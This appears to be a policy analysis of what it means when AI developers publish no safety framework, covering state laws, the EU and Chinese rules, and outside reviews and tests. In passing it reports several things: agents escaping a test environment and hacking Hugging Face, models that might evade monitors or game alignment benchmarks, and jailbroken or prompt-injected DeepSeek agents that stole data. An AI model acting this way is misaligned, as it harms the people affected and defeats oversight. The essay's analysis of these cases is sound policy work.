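Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish one, so an observer should usually learn more from the absence of their frameworks than from the absence of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, since those two companies made no such promise.

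Signatories knew what outsiders expected and had about nine months to produce a framework. A careful company could mostly write down what it already did, and missing the deadline would embarrass it. Careful signatories should therefore be more likely to publish one than careful companies that made no promise.

Suppose half of AI companies are careful, both among those that promised to publish a safety framework and among those that never did. If 85% of the careful companies and 98% of the careless ones that never promised publish nothing, a company in that group that publishes nothing still has about a 46% chance of being careful. Among signatories, suppose the rates are 20% and 60%, which would match METR's count, in which 40% of signatories had published nothing. A signatory that publishes nothing then has a 25% chance of being careful.

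An observer can learn more from a broken promise and still not think worse of the company that broke it than of one that never promised, because signing may itself have been evidence of care. If an observer thought a signatory had a 75% chance of being careful, its failure to publish would lower that to 50%, still slightly above the 46% for a company that never promised. The observer would have no strong reason to trust the signatory less than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

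A careful company could be three months late because it was busy or its lawyers wanted changes, but these excuses are much less convincing after sixteen months. Z.ai would also struggle to argue that it no longer builds frontier models, since the institute chose companies largely for their capable models. Mistral might have a slightly better case, because the institute also wanted at least one company from each of three continents.

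A broken promise is also direct evidence about whether a company keeps its word. If a company didn't complete the fairly easy task of writing a framework it had promised, observers have reason to doubt that it would keep a much harder promise inside one, such as holding back a finished model. They can conclude this without guessing at the company's private practices. The Seoul commitments don't support the same conclusion about DeepSeek or Alibaba, because neither company signed them.

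If observers criticised only the companies that break promises, refusing to sign a commitment would become the safest choice. Governments and large customers can avoid rewarding that choice by asking every developer with a near-frontier model to name a date by which it will publish a safety framework. A developer that misses its date will have broken a promise, and one that refuses to name a date can't claim it was never asked.

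## What silence means where the law requires disclosure

California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. In the European Union and China, developers submit safety documents to officials, and the public may never see them.

Where the law requires a framework, publishing one is much weaker evidence of care than where publishing is voluntary. Suppose half of the developers a law covers are careful, and 1% of the careful ones and 5% of the careless ones break the law by publishing nothing. A published framework then raises the chance that a developer is careful only from 50% to 51%. Publishing nothing lowers it to about 17%, but observers will rarely see this from a company they know the law covers. More often, the law doesn't cover the company, or a regulator has the document.

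### Who has to publish in California

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, depend on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

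| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic report on each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of the catastrophic risks assessed for each new model, with results | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of the risks from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
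| Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days | All frontier developers | The same office |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

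The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer that hardly ever uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so, but it would be in breach if it left the topic out.

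A company with no published framework may have too little revenue for the law to require one. Investors' money isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sells little doesn't have to publish a framework. Developers also seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train their models. Alibaba's revenue is far above the limit, for example, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its models exceed the computing limit, or whether California could enforce the law against a company that trains them in China.

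Suppose the law covers 40 of 100 developers, and 2 of those 40 publish nothing, along with 54 of the 60 it doesn't cover. Then 54 of the 56 silent companies, or 96%, are breaking no rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

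Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore tell a redacted passage from one the company never wrote. A redacted threshold is fairly good evidence that the company has set one, because the state could later ask to see the unredacted text.

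SB 53 also makes the developer's promises enforceable. A large developer that doesn't publish a framework, or doesn't follow the one it published, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a published framework more credible than it was, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect and used it to comply, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A commitment missing from a company's compliance framework may still appear in its voluntary policy, where breaking it carries no penalty under SB 53.

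The penalty is small for companies of this size, and lawmakers had considered a stricter law. According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These sources make it easy to notice a missing framework, but not a false statement inside one.

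### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with revenues above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for these developers. If it publishes the register, observers can check whether a silent company considers itself covered, which they usually can't do in California.

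Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find omissions that no reader of the published framework would notice.

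AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that the three states are moving the country towards a common baseline. Until January, though, a company that publishes nothing breaks neither the New York nor the Illinois law. A federal law could also override the state laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026, and California's SB 53 would, by its own terms, give way to such a law. If that happened, a company's silence would mean roughly what it meant when publication was voluntary.

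### What the EU's AI Office may have from Mistral

A company that signs the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that it meets its mandatory duties under the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Signatories with such models commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term that the Code, as quoted by METR, defines as going beyond best practice. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time they release it, or shortly afterwards in some cases.

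The duty to the public is much weaker. Signatories publish a summary of the framework only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. A company whose models are all as safe as comparable models that have already been through the process doesn't have to publish a summary.

Mistral signed the Code in 2025. If its largest model is above the threshold, the AI Office should have a framework from it. Mistral may not have published a summary because it decided one was unnecessary, because it believes its models fall outside the chapter, or because it is late. The second explanation would be hard to reconcile with its advertising, which presents its models as competitive with the best, but the other two are hard to tell apart from outside.

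When the law requires developers to file, even a confirmed filing would be only weak evidence of care. In the earlier example, where few careless developers filed, a filing raised the chance that a developer was careful from 25% to 67%. Under a legal duty, 95% of careful but silent developers and 80% of careless ones might file. A filing would then raise the chance only to 28%, while a failure to file would lower it to about 8%. The contents of the filing would be more useful, but only the AI Office can read them.

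None of this excuses Mistral from the promise it made in Seoul to publish a framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that a signatory can meet the EU's rules and still publish something. OpenAI uses the document both as its full framework under California law and as the public summary of a separate framework under the EU Code. Europeans and Californians can read the same document, but only the AI Office should have the fuller EU framework.

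### What Chinese developers file

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services that could influence public opinion to register and pass a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments behind them. The rules do not cover research models, or services that are not offered to the public in mainland China.

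The assessments mostly concern what a chatbot might say. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks in five groups, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of privacy or business secrets. Developers test their models with large question banks covering these risks. The document also tells them to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but sets no pass mark for these.

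A registered Chinese model has therefore passed an official test, but the test covers little of what a safety framework covers. DeepSeek or Alibaba could fully satisfy the regulator without deciding which dangerous capabilities would stop a release. The filing rules also don't require them to publish a framework, so the absence of one doesn't show that they haven't decided.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

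A developer can also publish the document the law requires and then say nothing about something in it. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had earlier checked the Seoul signatories against their promises, accused OpenAI of this in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

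OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also places models in tiers one to three by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards for these releases mentioned the tiers or had sections matching the four categories. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but requires the company to follow them.

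OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for cyberattack. It called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project countered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

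OpenAI's wording leaves it some discretion. The company wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but it didn't expressly promise to publish the tier. It also set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it described as an exploratory area, so it could hardly have assigned one. Manipulation isn't among the catastrophic risks in SB 53, and OpenAI seems to have included it because of the EU Code.

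For weapons, readers can largely infer the missing tier, because the new framework's second and third tiers closely follow the old one's High and Critical thresholds. The same is probably true for cyberattack, where Astra's Critical rating suggests the third tier.

Loss of control is the most serious gap. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems reading its written reasoning. OpenAI published results on how well it could monitor Astra's reasoning, and reported that the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions in realistic computer tasks. These results are relevant, but readers have to guess the tier. SB 53 requires a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework, along with its results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework, it arguably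 should have published the outcome in a recognisable form. If it made no such assessment, it may have skipped a step, since it wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk.

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so an observer can't treat the lack of a case as a finding that OpenAI complied.

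California has since acted against OpenAI over a different matter. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI now wanted a tougher version of the law, which it had opposed. The California Attorney General's Office announced an investigative subpoena in September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the state sued in November. The cover page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. But unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so the cover page doesn't settle whether SB 53 plays a part.

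According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 might not require reports of many such cases, because most of its categories of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the state is right, even a regulator with legal powers can fail to get the information it demands. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has worked constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

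### Silence inside a published policy

Silence inside a published policy means that the policy, or a report that follows from it, leaves out something the policy gives readers reason to expect. OpenAI's missing tier for loss of control is an example. Readers usually can't tell which tests a company ran and left out, but here they could check OpenAI's system cards against the company's own list of categories.

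This kind of silence can be stronger evidence than a missing framework, because a company that has written down a procedure can't easily claim it never saw the need for one. But the item may be missing for reasons other than concealment. OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating for cyberattack, which a company hiding bad results would have had good reason to hide. The tiers were also missing from every category in three releases. That looks more like a single decision to report under the older framework than separate attempts to hide each result, so an observer should count them as one omission. For loss of control, the older framework has no substitute, so the observer still doesn't know whether OpenAI has a rating.

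| Where the gap is | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| California: no public framework | The company is below a limit, or is breaking the law | Its revenue and estimates of its computing use |
| New York and Illinois: no public framework | Nothing under these laws until January 2027, then much the same as in California | New York's registrations and, from 2028, Illinois's audits |
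| EU Code: no public summary | The AI Office may have the full framework, or the safety chapter may not apply | Whether the company signed, and whether the AI Office will confirm a filing |
| China: no public framework | Very little, since developers file with regulators and mostly about content | Evidence of private tests for severe risks |
| Any regime: a result missing under a published framework | The company skipped a step, kept the result private or reported it under another name | Its other policies, and whether the gap recurs at the next release |

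## How well published policies track safety practice

Nobody can count careful developers directly, so researchers have mostly studied the published frameworks, and a few outsiders have looked at private files or tested the models. Both groups have found at best a weak link between publishing a framework and safer practice. Many published frameworks promise little, and at least one developer without a framework reports doing some of the work a framework would describe.

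### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a research nonprofit. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each one. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passage that supported it and their reasoning, so readers can check the scores.

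Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

| Area | What the framework should explain | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
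| Risk identification | How the company looks for dangers, including new ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |

The low governance scores are the hardest to excuse, because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. Yet seven of them scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role like that of an executive risk officer.

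Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to link a measure of danger to a measure of protection. For example, a framework could require that once a model can guide a novice through half the steps of making a pathogen, its filters stop 999 of every 1,000 such requests, and that the company pause if they can't. The company would also have to explain why one failure in 1,000 is acceptable. Most frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, they tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

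These scores are based on documents, and according to the paper, documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A careless company that copied another's policy could outscore a careful company that wrote little. Anthropic scored about four times as high as Cohere, but this doesn't mean Anthropic is four times as safe. Cohere probably lost points partly because it concentrated on risks to its business customers.

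Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. If so, outsiders lose less than they might think when a developer doesn't publish one, because the wording of a typical framework ("may consider", "as appropriate") is too loose for them to predict what the company would do.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

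Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, watermarking and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met.

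The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero on it.

A company could score zero and still guard its weights, because a zero meant only that the search found no adequate document. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They also acknowledged that a company might keep its security arrangements quiet for security reasons, and that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Eleven of the twelve safety frameworks now cover weight security, and most of those came out after the study's cutoff. Repeating the study would probably raise some of the zeros, even if no company had changed its security practices.

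The study's apparent link between publishing a framework and keeping promises may partly reflect how it scored companies. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, had all published a safety framework by December 2025. But the documents the study searched included safety frameworks, so a company could raise its score simply by publishing more. Two later publishers, Nvidia and Cohere, were outside the top six.

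### What reviewers saw behind Anthropic's reports

To compare a document with a company's practice, a reviewer must be able to see what the company left out. Anthropic has allowed METR to do this with Anthropic's regular risk reports.

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists other lapses from the document, including one in which unrestricted AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

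In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's internal version for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

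A reader of the public report could therefore have judged the risk correctly and still overestimated how good the monitoring was. That mistake would matter more with each new model, because the main reason for calling the risk low weakens as models become more capable.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but made no redactions. METR reports that Anthropic's feedback changed none of the conclusions.

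In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that could automate AI research. By November, METR had seen much more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even when a company publishes a threshold, tests its models and reports the results, an informed outsider can be unsure whether a model has crossed that threshold.

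Readers can check only part of that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on the redacted material. That is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, but it requires the public to trust METR.

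METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes another outside review, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and all four have published frameworks. These records contain no comparable inspection of Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so an observer who simply counted known lapses would rank Anthropic below those companies even though they may have had less outside scrutiny.

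A policy can also get weaker while practice gets stronger. In October 2026 a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed ways Anthropic had retreated, including dropping its unilateral pledge to pause. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and listed things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost, such as delaying Mythos and putting strong biological safeguards on its models (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Outsiders could see the delay, but they have less evidence about the safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several of these cases.

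### What Z.ai reports doing without a framework

Z.ai made the clearest public claim to have some safety practices without a published framework in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The company reported a safety team of ten or more people, emergency procedures, and an internal plan that it was withholding because the solutions remained uncertain.

These are Z.ai's own statements. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. You can also learn little about a safety team's work from its size, since ten people could be testing for biological risks or filtering forbidden political content.

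In the survey, Z.ai said it had not commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they had. Z.ai's admission makes its other answers slightly more believable, because a company that wanted only to look good might have skipped the question or the whole survey.

Z.ai's reason for withholding its plan is less convincing. Every developer is unsure of its solutions, and most published frameworks address loss of control by describing research the company still has to do. Z.ai could have done the same, and it promised in Seoul to publish a framework, with no exception for unfinished answers. The plan may be too thin to show, or the company may not want people to treat a tentative idea as a commitment.

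A company's unverified answers about its safety practices should change an observer's estimate only slightly. Suppose an observer gives a signatory with no published policy a 25% chance of being careful. If 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would claim to have a safety team and emergency procedures, the claim raises that chance to 33%. Showing an auditor a dated copy of the procedures would raise it much more.

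### Grades with and without a framework

In the current harms category of the institute's index, the five companies that publish frameworks did better on average than the four that don't, though the comparison is rough. Among the publishers, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D- and xAI got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which don't publish frameworks, each got a C-, higher than Meta and xAI. The other two companies that don't publish, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D- and an F.

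The table converts the letter grades to the institute's numerical scale, where C is 2, D is 1 and F is 0.

| What the institute graded | Average of the five publishers | Average of the four non-publishers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.42 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
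| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.45 |

The gap is smallest for current harms, where the reviewers relied least on what companies chose to disclose. They had publicly reported incidents and scores from other organisations' safety benchmarks. For risk assessment, the institute found that the weakest companies offered little of substance to assess, so some of the publishers' lead in that category must come from publishing itself.

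But safety frameworks are not mainly meant to address current harms. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. A company could fail badly at preventing such harms and still guard well against biological weapons. Products with more users also produce more incidents, and reviewers may be less likely to hear about incidents in China.

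Having a framework earned little credit by itself. In the safety frameworks category, xAI got a D for a published document that reviewers thought lacked any defined decision-making authority. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- with no document, partly because reviewers recognised their dedicated safety teams.

Nine companies are too few to settle whether publishers cause less harm. The five publishers average 1.48 on current harms, but 31 of the 126 possible groups of five would average at least that much. If publication had nothing to do with the grades, the publishers would therefore score this well about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on individual companies. Most of the gap disappears if we exclude Anthropic, which lowers the publishers' average to 1.18, or Mistral, which raises the other group's to 1.37.

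The grades also come from a single panel of seven experts. Not all of them graded every category, and each could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed that Z.ai deserved a better grade than Meta. The reviewers knew which companies had published frameworks, and a good impression of a framework may have affected their other judgements. A fairer test would cover many more companies and use graders who didn't know which ones had published frameworks.

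### Testing the model directly

Anyone with access to a model can test some of its safeguards without seeing a policy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with DeepSeek in 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models included OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4.

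In jailbreaking tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also tested whether malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its task. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions, and that in simulations the diverted agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.

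A result like this can easily be stronger evidence than a missing document. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 46% chance that a company that never promised a framework carefully protects its models against misuse. If 5% of companies that do so would release a model this easy to jailbreak, compared with 50% of companies that don't, the test result lowers that chance to about 8%.

The 94% result on the jailbreaking test doesn't show what DeepSeek did before the release. The company may never have run such a test, or may have seen the problem and released the model anyway. A published limit on jailbreaking would have let outsiders see whether the result broke the company's own rule.

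The tester wasn't neutral either, because it was an American agency evaluating a Chinese competitor, and it also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek releases its weights, so other researchers can download the same models and check the security figures. Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba have also released the weights of some major models, so outsiders can run similar tests on those.

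However, the results go out of date quickly. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, and the figures for R1-0528 are a poor guide to how V4 behaves. The refusal rate that Mistral reported for Large 4 cannot replace a comparable test, because Mistral used different prompts and had an interest in the outcome.

Testing also works better for some dangers than for others. An evaluator can count how many harmful requests a model answers, but has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about such risks that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. For these risks, observers have to rely more on the developer's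 account of how it monitors its systems and when it would stop, so they lose the most information here when a developer publishes no policy.

### Asking and being refused

The institute has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its reviewers also sometimes disagreed on how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Both observations were correct, but neither shows whether employees there could safely raise a concern.

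Observers can also ask the company directly. The institute emailed its survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Four of the five companies with published frameworks replied, but of the four without one, only Z.ai did.

A company that ignores a direct question can't easily claim it didn't know anyone was interested. Suppose an observer thinks a company without a framework has a 25% chance of being careful, and expects 60% of careful companies in its position and 30% of careless ones to answer a survey. An answer would raise the chance to 40%, and silence would lower it to 16%. But silence adds almost no evidence if the company tells outsiders nothing on principle.

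xAI can't easily plead a standing policy of that kind, because it had answered the institute's survey before. In 2026 it failed to reply, even though it was publishing new versions of its framework. A company that stops answering has changed its behaviour, and the change calls for an explanation. It might be something as dull as the departure of the employee who used to fill in the form. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which makes the dull explanation rather less comforting.

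A refusal is more informative when a careful company could have answered easily. The institute's survey had 35 questions, some about confidential arrangements with outside testers, so a busy company might reasonably leave it unanswered. A company would have more trouble justifying a refusal to tell a large customer who inside the company can stop a release, because an honest answer takes one sentence and gives nothing useful to a thief or a competitor.

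The same question is worth asking companies that do publish. The institute still couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives. A direct question might also have cleared up OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Customers and governments are better placed to ask than a nonprofit because they can make a contract or licence conditional on the answer.

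## Armed forces and the publication of military AI policy

A government can't insist on answers from a foreign army the way a large customer can from an AI company before signing a contract. It has to judge a rival's military AI from official statements and publications, weapons seen in use, and intelligence. Armed forces keep most details of their weapons secret, so the lack of a published AI policy is usually weak evidence that they lack precautions. The evidence is stronger if the state used to publish such a policy, or publishes one on comparable weapons.

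### The American directive

The United States has published one of the most detailed policies, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test such weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.

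The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires most new systems to be approved by three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, notes that the department can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

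The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon or require a person to approve each attack. But a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Because the directive is public, anyone can see that its rule is looser than the official's description.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion matters more now that commanders use general-purpose AI models to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating this whole process as a weapon would require a new definition.

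The Pentagon publishes its review procedure but not the results. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed review by senior officials. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss any weapon's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Their silence is more informative than most because the department had earlier answered "none". If, for example, it would decline to answer 40% of the time when it had no reviews to report and 95% of the time when it had some, its refusal would raise the chance that reviews had begun from 50% to about 70%. A senior defence expert provided better evidence in August 2023 by telling DefenseScoop that the process had started.

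The directive's present status is unclear. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued new rules and kept them secret. Secrecy would break with its habit of publishing the directive and give outsiders a good reason to ask what had changed.

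The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo with target dates for nominating a commander and creating careers in robotics. None of the milestones she reports concerns safety testing. Observers can infer little from this, because no one would expect a one-page schedule to include testing rules.

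### What other states have endorsed

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a policy in 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive adds procedures for managing the risks of military AI. Like the American rule on human judgement, the 2022 policy leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

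Many more states have endorsed joint statements. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Its ten non-binding measures include legal reviews, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* lists China, Russia, Israel and India among the states that had not endorsed it.

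The declaration's first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 did not. The United States still held that position, so an observer who inferred a change of policy from the omission would have been wrong. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

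A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced three more statements. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares them.

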